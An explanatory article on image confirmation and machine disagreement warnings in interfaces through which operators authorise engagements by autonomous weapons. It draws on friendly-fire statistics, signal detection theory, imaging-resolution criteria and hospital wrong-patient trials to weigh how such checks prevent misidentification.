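# Image confirmation of targets and machine warnings when an autonomous system disagrees with a human decision to engage

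## How engagements are authorised and how misidentification happens

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular person, vehicle or place. Image confirmation and disagreement warnings are two additions to the interface through which a person authorises an engagement against something an autonomous system has detected. With image confirmation, the operator sees a picture of the detected entity and must judge it before the engagement can go ahead. A disagreement warning appears after that judgement if the system's own assessment contradicts the operator's decision. Both are meant to prevent misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian, a friendly soldier or some other protected entity for a lawful target, or the reverse.

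Soldiers misidentified targets long before machines were involved. In November 1758, two British detachments, one of them under George Washington, mistook each other for the French on a foggy evening in Pennsylvania and killed between 13 and 40 men. Targeting is now faster and involves more software. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is among the cases in the background of that debate.

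### How common it is

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. The share looks extreme partly because enemy fire killed so few. But *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, also found that friendly fire accounted for 12 per cent or more of casualties in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam wherever good data existed, compared with the 2 per cent that military writers used to quote.

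The 2003 invasion of Iraq falls in the same range, with 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations. CNA also attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which soldiers aimed at civilians they believed to be fighters. This was about as common as civilians being hit because they were near a legitimate target.

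These figures are shares of casualties and don't measure how many of a thousand intended engagements are misidentifications. Whether a warning is worth having depends heavily on that base rate.

Friendly fire also has causes other than misidentification. According to US Army figures on 58 incidents of direct fire (shooting at something the shooter can see) in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentification caused 26 per cent and poor coordination 45 per cent. A RAND study of 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center, summarised by the Office of Technology Assessment, examined 18 cases of friendly fire. In half of them, knowing where a neighbouring unit was would have been enough to prevent the shot. Crews needed a device to tell friend from foe at the moment of firing in only a sixth of the cases.

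An army can fit its own vehicles with radios, transponders and position reporting. Farmers have none of these, so their safety depends much more on someone identifying them correctly by sight. This probably partly explains why misidentification makes up a larger share of the civilian figure than of the friendly-fire figure, though the two figures come from different wars, and one counts casualties while the other counts incidents.

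### One engagement, step by step

The Office of Technology Assessment divides an attack into detecting something, classifying it, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. A hypothetical case shows where image confirmation and machine warnings would fit in this sequence.

A platoon is guarding a road into a village at dusk while an unmanned aircraft with a thermal camera watches the approaches. The aircraft's software marks a warm shape, which could be a rock that has held the day's heat. Then the shape moves, and the software tries to classify it in steps: rock or vehicle, wheels or tracks, truck or armoured carrier, friendly or enemy. Software that marks or labels possible targets for a person to judge is called aided target recognition. Here it gets only as far as "pickup truck, long object in the back". The platoon has heard over the radio that a truck with a mounted gun is on its way.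 The operator connects the label with the radio report and orders the engagement, and the weapon fires.

Image confirmation would come between the label and the order. The operator would have to look at the truck and the long object before the order could take effect. The disagreement warning would come between the order and the shot. Suppose that by then the software has processed more frames and changed its assessment to "civilian truck carrying pipes". Without a warning, the weapon would fire and the new assessment would go unused. The warning would give the operator a reason to stop and look again, if there is time.

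The case also shows why it matters to distinguish detection, recognition and identification. Detecting something means establishing that it is there. Recognising it means establishing its class, such as a truck, a tank or a person. Identifying it means establishing which one it is, and for an engagement that includes whose it is and whether it is a lawful target. An observer can get the class right and still not know either of those things. In 1991, for example, the Syrians, who were American allies, drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis.

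A similar misidentification happened in Kunar Province, Afghanistan, on 15 May 2011. US soldiers at an observation post had been attacked every day for a week when they saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a place from which they had been attacked before. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung on the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. According to CNA, the attack killed one and wounded four, aged 6 to 17. The soldiers were right that they had seen people, but they misjudged who the people were and what they were doing because, after a week of attacks, they already expected to see attackers.

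A good look at the target can overturn that kind of expectation. During the Gulf War, a group of American tanks destroyed two Iraqi tanks that crossed in front of them. Minutes later, two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Radio reports had placed all friendly vehicles behind the American tanks, so everything the crews knew suggested that these were also Iraqi. But a gunner noticed "hot wheels" on the thermal image, a mark of US infantry fighting vehicles, and stopped the shot by calling out to hold fire. The vehicles were American scouts.

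### In the loop and on the loop

On the village road, nothing happened until the operator gave an order, which is control with a human in the loop. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines this and control with a human on the loop for a weapon that finds and classifies entities by itself. In the loop, an engagement proceeds only if the operator actively authorises it. On the loop, it proceeds unless the operator aborts it. An operator who does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or unsure therefore prevents an engagement in the loop but permits one on the loop.

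US policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon is "operator-supervised" if it can select and engage targets by itself but an operator can step in and stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates these terms with "in the loop" and "on the loop", but notes that the vocabulary remains unsettled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

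The category can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides on each engagement, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. The category can also depend on policy. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision.

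The value of image confirmation depends largely on this distinction, because an operator who is still studying the picture when the weapon fires has received information but has not confirmed the target. A disagreement warning can work whether the operator is in the loop or on it, since it requires only a human decision that conflicts with the machine's classification. In Douer and Meyer's scheme, the operator in either role can always make such a decision by ordering an engagement of something the machine has classified as a non-target.

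The 2023 directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not include showing a picture of the target or reporting that the system's assessment contradicts the operator's. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This plainly includes a missile that strays, but it is less clear whether it includes a strike on the truck the operator intended to hit, in the false belief that it carried a gun.

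### The four combinations

Operator and system can each come down on the side of engaging or holding.

| | System's assessment: target | System's assessment: not a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator engages** | They agree, so no warning appears. If both are wrong, the image may still expose the mistake. | The disagreement warning appears and gives a reason to stop. |
| **Operator holds** | They disagree, and a message here would be a reason to fire. | They agree and nothing happens. If both are wrong, a real threat goes free. |

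The main concern here is the operator who engages against the system's assessment. The opposite disagreement, where the operator holds fire and the system's assessment is "target", is more dangerous when the system is wrong. An operator who heeds a mistaken warning against engaging lets a lawful target escape, at least for the moment, whereas one who heeds a mistaken message in favour of engaging kills someone they had been about to spare, at the software's prompting. Using the machine to challenge decisions to fire therefore requires much less trust in its assessments than using it to challenge decisions to hold fire.

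A hold is a pause until a stated condition is met. The operator can usually still decide whether to fire after looking again, asking someone or waiting for a truck to come closer, whereas a shot usually can't be undone.

How far this applies depends on the situation. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts fighters defending a wide area with the defenders of an aircraft carrier. The fighters can treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly, because another layer of defence can still engage an intruder they let pass. The carrier's defenders treat an approaching unknown as hostile, because a single attacker that reaches the carrier can put it out of action for a long time. Tank crews are closer to the carrier's situation, since the tank that shoots first has a large advantage and the crew's own lives are at stake. In cases like these a false warning, one given when the operator's decision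 was right, can get friendly forces or civilians killed, so the asymmetry still exists but is not decisive by itself.

### Errors and thresholds

The operator and the software both sort uncertain evidence into "target" and "not a target". In signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions in psychology and radar engineering, classifying a real target as a target is a hit, whether or not a weapon strikes anything. Passing over a real target is a miss, and classifying a non-target as a target is a false alarm. Both safeguards exist to prevent the harm that results when an operator acts on a false alarm.

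How often each error occurs depends on the observer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from non-targets, and on their decision threshold, which is how much evidence they require before calling something a target. In the usual model, targets and non-targets each produce a bell-shaped spread of evidence, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If d′ is 2 and the threshold is halfway between the peaks, the observer correctly identifies 84 per cent of targets (hits) and mistakes 16 per cent of non-targets for targets (false alarms). Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but hits fall to 50 per cent. If d′ then rises to 3, hits return to 84 per cent and false alarms stay at about 2 per cent. More caution alone reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, while better evidence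 can reduce both errors. A clear image should provide better evidence. A warning may also add evidence, or it may only make the operator more cautious.

Where the threshold ought to lie depends on what the errors cost. The rule is to engage only if

P(target) / P(not a target) > cost of a wrongful engagement / cost of a missed one,

where the probabilities take in everything the observer knows. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed one, the operator should be at least 90 per cent sure. If it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. Douer and Meyer note that whoever sets these values can attach a very high cost to classifying a civilian as a legitimate target.

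The more danger a shooter perceives, the less evidence they require before judging a target hostile. In extreme danger, they treat an ambiguous shape as hostile unless something proves it friendly. Recent experience has a similar effect. In training exercises, air-defence crews who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to.

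In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational operator uses two thresholds for deciding to engage, a lower one for entities the machine classifies as targets and a higher one for those it classifies as non-targets. A disagreement warning serves as a reminder to use the higher one. The model assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is at classifying, and that person and machine observe unrelated properties of the entity, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. If both rely on the same blurred thermal image, the blur can mislead both, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

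The same terms apply to the warning, except that the thing to detect is now the operator's mistake. A hit is a warning against a wrong decision, and a false alarm is a warning against a correct one. Warning precision, the share of warnings that are correct, depends on the base rate of operator mistakes as well as on the software.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or overlook what it does not flag without checking, complicates all of this. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a false identification by decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. That is reassuring only if the person checks. On the village road, the bias might lead the operator to heed a warning, whether or not the warning is correct. It might equally lead the operator to treat the absence of a warning as support for firing, when the software merely had too little information.

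## What an image of the target can and cannot tell the operator

Image confirmation can prevent a misidentification only if the image shows a feature that distinguishes a lawful target from things that look like one, and the operator can make that feature out. Resolution limits what anyone can make out, so it needs to be considered before how to present the image.

### How much detail a judgement needs

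The usual yardstick is the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson, a researcher on night-vision equipment, drew up in 1958. He measured detail in cycles. A cycle is a pair of bars, one light and one dark, and an image has four cycles "on target" if an observer can just make out four such pairs across the object. As Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, report, Johnson's observers had a 50 per cent chance of detecting an object at about 1 cycle, of recognising its class at 4, and of identifying it within its class at 6.4. Many people remember these numbers as the detail that is "enough", but they only mark even odds. A formula from 1974 gives the chance at other levels of detail:

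P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N50)

Here N is the number of cycles on target and N50 is the number that gives a 50 per cent chance. At 4 cycles, observers have a 50 per cent chance of recognising a truck as a truck, but about a 19 per cent chance of identifying which truck it is. Doubling the number of cycles from 6.4 to 12.8 raises the chance of identification from 50 to about 94 per cent, and halving it to 3.2 cuts the chance to about 11 per cent.

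A camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle, so 6.4 cycles take about 13 pixels. If the pickup truck on the village road is two metres across its narrow side, each pixel covers about 15 centimetres, and a pipe or gun barrel ten centimetres thick is less than one pixel wide. Johnson's count covers the whole object, so the operator might well identify the model of the truck and still have little chance of telling pipes from a gun. The lawfulness of an engagement can depend on such a small part of the object.

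Johnson's "identification" is also narrow. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) explains it as telling a Ford from a Chevrolet. Identification in this sense does not include determining who owns the car.

The criteria have predicted later test results poorly. Sjaardema and colleagues collect results in which the N50 for detection ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles across 24 infrared tests, and from 0.72 to 11.7 across eight tests in visible light. Background clutter explains some of the spread. In one experiment, the N50 was 0.5 in plain scenes and 2.5 in cluttered ones. Results vary between observers too, and individual scores in a study of letters and numbers ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. Much also depends on whether the distinctive parts of an object are in view. The Gulf War gunner noticed one such part,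 the "hot wheels", and a higher-resolution image that did not show them might not have saved the American scouts.

In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they account only for the finest detail an imager can resolve. Two cameras with the same limit get the same score, even if one shows larger shapes in strong contrast and the other shows them faintly. The replacement, the targeting task performance metric, adds up how far the contrast exceeds what the eye needs at every scale from coarse to fine. It predicts better, but researchers have to measure its threshold again for each combination of camera, scene and target. A designer can reasonably use either measure to reject pictures that are too poor to judge, but neither can be used to establish that a picture is good enough for a particular operator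 to judge a particular truck.

### What a sharp picture leaves out

A sufficiently detailed image can show some of the facts that matter to an engagement, such as the shape of a vehicle, its markings or a child in the frame. What it shows also depends on the sensor. In a 2003 test on tanks that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 7.5 cycles in visible light but 11.5 in infrared, and the experimenter suspected that the thermal image had lost details such as paint colour. A protective emblem painted on a roof might not appear in a thermal image for the same reason.

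An image can partly show what people are doing. Researchers have tried to establish how much detail an observer needs to tell someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe, a judgement similar to the one the soldiers in Kunar got wrong about girls with sickles. An image cannot reliably show who uses a building, whether a driver is a fighter or a farmer, or what a group of people intends to do next. Legal status can be just as hard to see, since a wounded fighter who can no longer fight may look like one lying in wait. An operator can guess at such things from a picture, but the guess rests on what the operator already believes about the place and the people.

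A sharp picture can therefore support a wrong belief. The rule for combining a picture with earlier information is

odds after = odds before × P(picture if target) / P(picture if not a target).

Suppose a radio report about a truck with a mounted gun makes the operator 80 per cent sure of the target, or odds of 4 to 1. A crisp image then shows a pickup. Gun trucks and farm trucks both look like pickups, so the image is about equally likely with either, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. But the operator expected a pickup and can easily count seeing one as confirmation. Better resolution makes the same view more convincing without helping to distinguish a gun truck from a farm truck.

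A view into the back of the truck is more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a barrel shape would be visible on 80 per cent of gun trucks and something similar on 5 per cent of the others. Seeing the shape multiplies the odds by 16, and the operator can be about 98 per cent sure. If the operator looks properly and doesn't see it, they can be only about 46 per cent sure. The most important thing about the picture is therefore whether it covers the part of the target that would look different if the operator were wrong.

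### Framing, timing and angle

A close crop fills the screen with the object, which helps operators catch mistakes about the object itself, such as taking wheels for tracks. But it removes everything outside the crop, such as a child standing ten metres from a targeted truck. It also removes clues to size, so a child and an adult can look much alike if the software enlarges every figure to fill the frame. Enlarging 13 pixels to fit a bigger screen does not add detail.

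The wider scene keeps the child and the sense of scale, but the operator has to find the child. Sjaardema and colleagues cite observations from 1969 that people search the likely parts of a scene too much and neglect the rest, so an operator looking at a truck may miss a bystander near the edge. Surroundings can also strengthen an expectation, as the ridge near an earlier attack did in Kunar. Showing both views together, with the crop outlined on the wider scene, is probably the best arrangement, though this is inferred from how people search rather than from a trial comparing the layouts.

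Live video shows an operator movement and changes that a still cannot, such as a truck stopping at a house and people getting out. But radio links often carry less data than a camera produces, so software compresses the video and discards detail. In *Visual acuity, contrast sensitivity, and range performance with compressed motion video* (2010), observers judged which way small triangles pointed while the camera was still or moving, at several levels of compression. Their ability to see fine detail held up well, but their ability to see faint contrasts fell sharply when motion was combined with heavy compression. A live feed from a moving aircraft may therefore hide a dim figure against a dim background, though a stored still would show it.

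The harm from compression also depends on the task. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance in the Mini-RPV*, a US Army study from 1980, tested people on video from a small remotely piloted aircraft. They became significantly worse at detecting vehicles at a compression of 15 to 1, but their ability to recognize them was already worse at 7.5 to 1. Between those levels, an operator could find a vehicle about as well as before but was worse at telling what it was, which is awkward for image confirmation because the picture still looks usable.

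Newer compression methods do much better, at least on still images. *Evaluation of the tactical utility of compressed imagery* (2002) found that radar images stayed nearly as useful when two such methods compressed them 50 to 1 and 100 to 1, though vehicles were slightly harder to count and identify. Standard JPEG images fared worse. The compression ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is good enough to judge from.

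*Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, an Army report by Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), describes an experiment with much higher compression, up to 2,000 to 1. Sixteen people watched photographs of an office complex at four a second and pressed a button whenever they saw a chair. Each person saw all 1,800 photographs, 180 of which contained a chair, uncompressed and at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 to 1. The report includes a plan of analysis, but the only human result it gives is that performance degraded at high compression. The task also required people to recognize only a class of object, and an operator who can spot a chair at 500 to 1 might still fail to see what a man is holding.

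When a data link can't carry video at both full frame rate and full resolution, the designer has to choose which to reduce. *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study* found that frame rate mattered more for some of a drone operator's tasks and resolution for others. An operator can misjudge what people are doing if the frame rate is too low, or what they are or are carrying if the resolution is too low. One remedy is to send a high-resolution still image alongside a lower-quality live feed.

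An operator who cannot see when a still image was captured will tend to treat it as current. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in ten seconds, and another vehicle may by then be where it was. An image of a building may be months or years out of date, as with the imagery at Minab. Showing the capture time lets the operator catch this error, but the displayed time can mislead if it is when the image arrived or when software last processed it, because an old image then looks new. Even a recent image of a closed door does not show who is behind it.

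The viewing angle matters about as much as the sharpness of the image. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (1998), See, Schneider and Kuperman had ten operators look for a missile launcher in 1,560 simulated radar images. The operators discriminated less well, took longer and felt less confident when the launcher pointed straight towards or away from the sensor than when it stood side-on or at a slant. Sjaardema and colleagues mention a study of aircraft in which the rate of correct identification varied by as much as 60 per cent with the viewing angle.

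A second view can therefore expose a mistake about shape that the first one hid. But those experiments compared different angles and did not compare one picture with several, so they support waiting for a better angle more directly than showing the operator more views. Several views can also look like independent evidence when they are not. For example, if one camera takes three frames through the same bank of haze, the haze affects all three. If the tracking software has switched from one truck to another between frames, the operator may think the gun seen on the first truck is at the second truck's position.

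### Boxes, labels and confidence scores

Aided target recognition software can supply an image and add markings to it. A box directs the operator's attention, a label gives the software's judgement, and a score puts a number on that judgement. A box is most helpful when the operator would otherwise miss something, and most harmful when it draws attention to the wrong place.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) measured both effects. Twelve people tried to click on a missile launcher in 180 real radar images, once without boxes and once with four boxes on each image. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles. In a third of the images, all four boxes lay on background. In another third, boxes marked the launcher and a similar truck, and in the rest they marked all three vehicles. The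 percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Boxes | Open ground | Tree line | Scattered trees | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| All four false | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| On launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| On all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

Overall, the boxes did not change accuracy, which was 79 per cent with and without them, but they raised average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. When every box was false, people did worse than with no aid, but only in cluttered scenes. On open ground, everyone still found the launcher.

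The third row contains the most worrying result for image confirmation. In scenes with scattered trees, people were much more confident with boxes on the launcher and the truck than without them (4.3 against 3.1), but they were, if anything, less accurate (53 per cent against 63).

The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and the first row averages all the images, while each of the other rows covers a third of them. The images that defeated the software may have been harder for people as well. There was always a launcher to find, so the experiment can't show how often a false box would lead someone to pick out a target where none existed. Software has improved greatly since 1997 and will produce fewer false boxes, but it is less clear that people have become better at ignoring them.

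Software that accurately marks armed people in an image can help an operator avoid mistaking bystanders for targets. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019), 120 people searched crowded outdoor scenes for armed individuals among unarmed ones. In some sessions, software drew boxes around people, using red for those it classed as armed. With the boxes, both strong and weak searchers reported fewer unarmed people as armed. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly, so the benefit may have come from a stricter threshold for calling someone armed rather than from seeing better. Even so, reducing false alarms is the purpose of image confirmation. The weaker searchers did no better with the boxes than the software did alone, so they added little as a check on it.

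A label goes further than a box because it classifies the target for the operator. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this on soldiers in virtual reality, with usable data from 29. A figure walked towards each soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to judge from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy while also watching windows for a civilian. Some trials showed only a box around the figure. Others added a simulated estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, which changed continuously as it approached and was shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots.

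The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, but found little evidence that they changed the overall error rate. The pattern of errors did shift. When the camouflage was distinct but the figure started far away, the figure was friendly in 18 per cent of "enemy" answers with the box alone, 39 per cent with the bar and 33 per cent with the dots. For figures that started nearer, the rates were 10, 10 and 5 per cent.

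These numbers are rough. The plausible range is 6 to 34 per cent for the box alone and 20 to 47 for the dots, and the range printed for the bar does not contain the estimate, which looks like a misprint. Still, once an estimate was on the screen, the soldiers' usual caution about calling someone an enemy was no longer apparent for distant figures. Gardony and colleagues think this suggests that people trust the software more when they can see less. In their simulation, the soldiers relied on the estimate most at a distance, where it was also least accurate. A real system that relied on the same blurred image as the operator would often have the same weakness.

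An operator who sees several possible labels might rely less on any one of them. See and colleagues' 1997 report reviews a 1996 experiment in which an aid that listed the three closest matches in order gave better results than simpler aids when the software was accurate. When the software raised many false alarms, the same list gave the worst results of the aided conditions. A list such as "mounted gun, pipes, ladder" would probably help only if the software were accurate enough to include the right answer.

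A low confidence score can help the operator catch an error because it gives a reason to look again. A high score is harder to use. "90 per cent" is meaningful only if nine in ten such labels are right in similar conditions, and Ratches and colleagues found that early recognition software did significantly worse on targets and surroundings outside its training data. Gardony and colleagues describe the same problem in current algorithms. The software can still give a high score to a wrong label for a farm machine that was not in its training data.

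An operator can check a label that describes something visible, such as "long object in the back", against the image and disagree with it. The label "hostile" includes a claim about intent, which the image cannot settle, so the operator can only accept the label or distrust it.

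## Making the confirmation step a real check

An operator can approve an engagement without really looking at the image, however good it is. Whether they look depends partly on what the interface requires them to do. For the truck on the village road, it could require a single click under the picture, or make the operator type in the truck's track number, which the software assigns to each object it follows. It could hide the software's label until the operator has said what they see. It could also display a question such as "what marks this as military?", or send the picture to a second person.

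The closest measurements come from hospitals, where clinicians order drugs and tests by computer and sometimes place an order in the wrong patient's record.

### Clicking and retyping

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial covering 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group of clinicians worked as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue, and a third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent (plausible range 2 to 28), and retyping cut them by 40 per cent (29 to 50). A person can click without reading the name, but to type the initials they must at least read or remember them. Even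 with retyping, about three in five of the errors still happened.

The trial counted an order as a probable error if the clinician withdrew it within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers checked 223 such events and found that 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses every error that nobody noticed. In principle, a check could lower the count by making clinicians more confident in a wrong order and less likely to catch it later, though that probably doesn't explain a fall of 40 per cent.

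Retyping takes longer than clicking, but a smaller project also found it effective. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35 per cent fall in probable wrong-patient orders over eight weeks when clinicians had to re-enter the patient's identity.

A forced pause prevents people from confirming immediately. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later they were still 24.8 per cent below the old rate, so the step had lost only about a sixth of its effect, although this was a before-and-after comparison and other changes in the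 departments may have affected the later figure. Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each prompt, which adds up to 1.5 hours, or about 1,300 prompts, for every error prevented.

### Slips and false beliefs

Clinicians who place an order for the wrong patient usually know which patient they mean but have the wrong record open. Operators can make the same kind of error by selecting the wrong one of two trucks, or by not noticing that the tracking software has jumped from one to the other. Retyping an identifier taken from the original order could catch these errors, and the hospital trial is reasonable evidence that it would work better than a click.

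The soldiers in Kunar, however, knew which people they meant to shoot but were wrong about who those people were, so they would have retyped any identifier correctly and then fired. The hospital percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many misidentifications of that kind a confirmation step would prevent. Clinicians can also withdraw an order if they notice the slip, whereas an operator can't withdraw a shot and may never learn that it hit a farmer.

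Hospitals have also tried showing clinicians a photograph of the patient. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analysed 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Some records had the photograph at the top of the screen, and clinicians didn't have to click on anything. The rate of probable wrong-patient orders was 133 per 100,000 with a photograph and 186 without. Adjusted for differences between patients and clinicians, the odds of such an order were 43 per cent lower with a photograph.

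The photographs were not assigned at random. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, but they were also less likely to have a wrong order placed for them. This particular difference made the photographs look less useful than they were, so the adjusted effect is larger than the raw one. A later study of children's hospitals by Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of these events were 40 per cent lower with a photograph, but could not establish whether clinicians had looked at it.

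These results are encouraging for image confirmation because they suggest that a well-placed picture can help without adding a step. But a clinician has often met the patient and can recognize a wrong face at once, whereas an operator has usually never seen the truck before. To get a similar benefit, the interface would have to show the current view beside an earlier image of the vehicle that the order was about. That could expose a switch between two trucks, but it wouldn't catch an original misidentification, such as a farmer's truck mistaken for a target, because the images would still match.

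People also work around checks that get in their way. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe hospital staff scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, which satisfies the software without confirming who is in the bed. They also explain that the updated US guidance dropped a recommendation to limit clinicians to one open patient record at a time because a randomised trial found no reduction in errors and some clinicians got round the limit by using a colleague's login. A military confirmation step could fail in the same way if, for example, operators paste in the track number instead of reading it.

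### Judging before the label appears

Hiding the software's label at first is meant to protect the operator's own judgement, which the label could sway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, after ten correct ones had established trust.

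In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or ask for it. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the others.

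With the extra steps, the share of people who picked the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI got 49 per cent right on the same questions, so the steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. They did not significantly change accuracy across all questions, and people found them more complex. Answering first was not significantly better than just waiting.

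Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. Those who judged first reported 65 per cent of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71 per cent for the others. Both groups took about the same time, presumably because everyone had to study the X-ray anyway.

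On the findings where experts usually agree, the two groups' accuracy depended on whether the AI was right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw the AI's assessment first** | 96% | 62% |
| **Judged first** | 94% | 66% |

If the results are taken at face value, judging first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small for a study of 19 people, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but the trade-off is real and gets less favourable as software improves.

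Later studies disagree on whether people should see AI advice before or after making their own judgement, possibly because the answer depends on how good the advice is. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment on the timing of AI advice, physicians did best when the advice came after their own first diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, found average scores of 85 per cent when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they saw it second and 75 per cent without it. The difference between seeing it first and second was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw it first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so deferring to it was a good strategy in that trial.

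For engagements, the better reason to have operators judge the image before seeing the software's label is that a disagreement warning depends on their independent judgment. If the software wrongly labels the truck "hostile" and the operator adopts the label, the two agree and no warning appears. An operator who has first written "pickup, can't see what's in the back" has at least recorded a doubt that the label would otherwise have hidden.

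However, committing to a judgement first can make people reluctant to change it. Fogliato's radiologists revised only 5 per cent of the judgements that conflicted with the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the surer people had been of their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. A warning may therefore be less likely to stop an operator who has confidently typed "gun truck".

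The label also has to be hidden everywhere the operator might see it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the radiologists' case list showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal before they opened them. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans together, then switched to different software for the rest. A red marker on a map or a queue sorted by threat would also reveal how the system had labeled a truck.

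### Questions and second people

Asking the operator "What marks this as military?" tests a false belief more directly than an identifier does, because the operator has to point to a feature in the image and say what it is. In the village example, the honest answer would be "a long object in the back", which fits pipes as well as a gun. Someone who expects a gun can easily find something to call one, so a question such as "What would look different if this were a farm truck?" might work better. Buçinca and colleagues note that medicine already uses a related technique, in which a doctor is asked to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

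The evidence for using such questions in targeting is indirect, and it is unclear how long they take to answer. Choosing a feature and explaining it would probably take longer than retyping initials. Operators may also settle on a stock answer with repetition, especially if the interface offers a menu that always lists "weapon visible" first.

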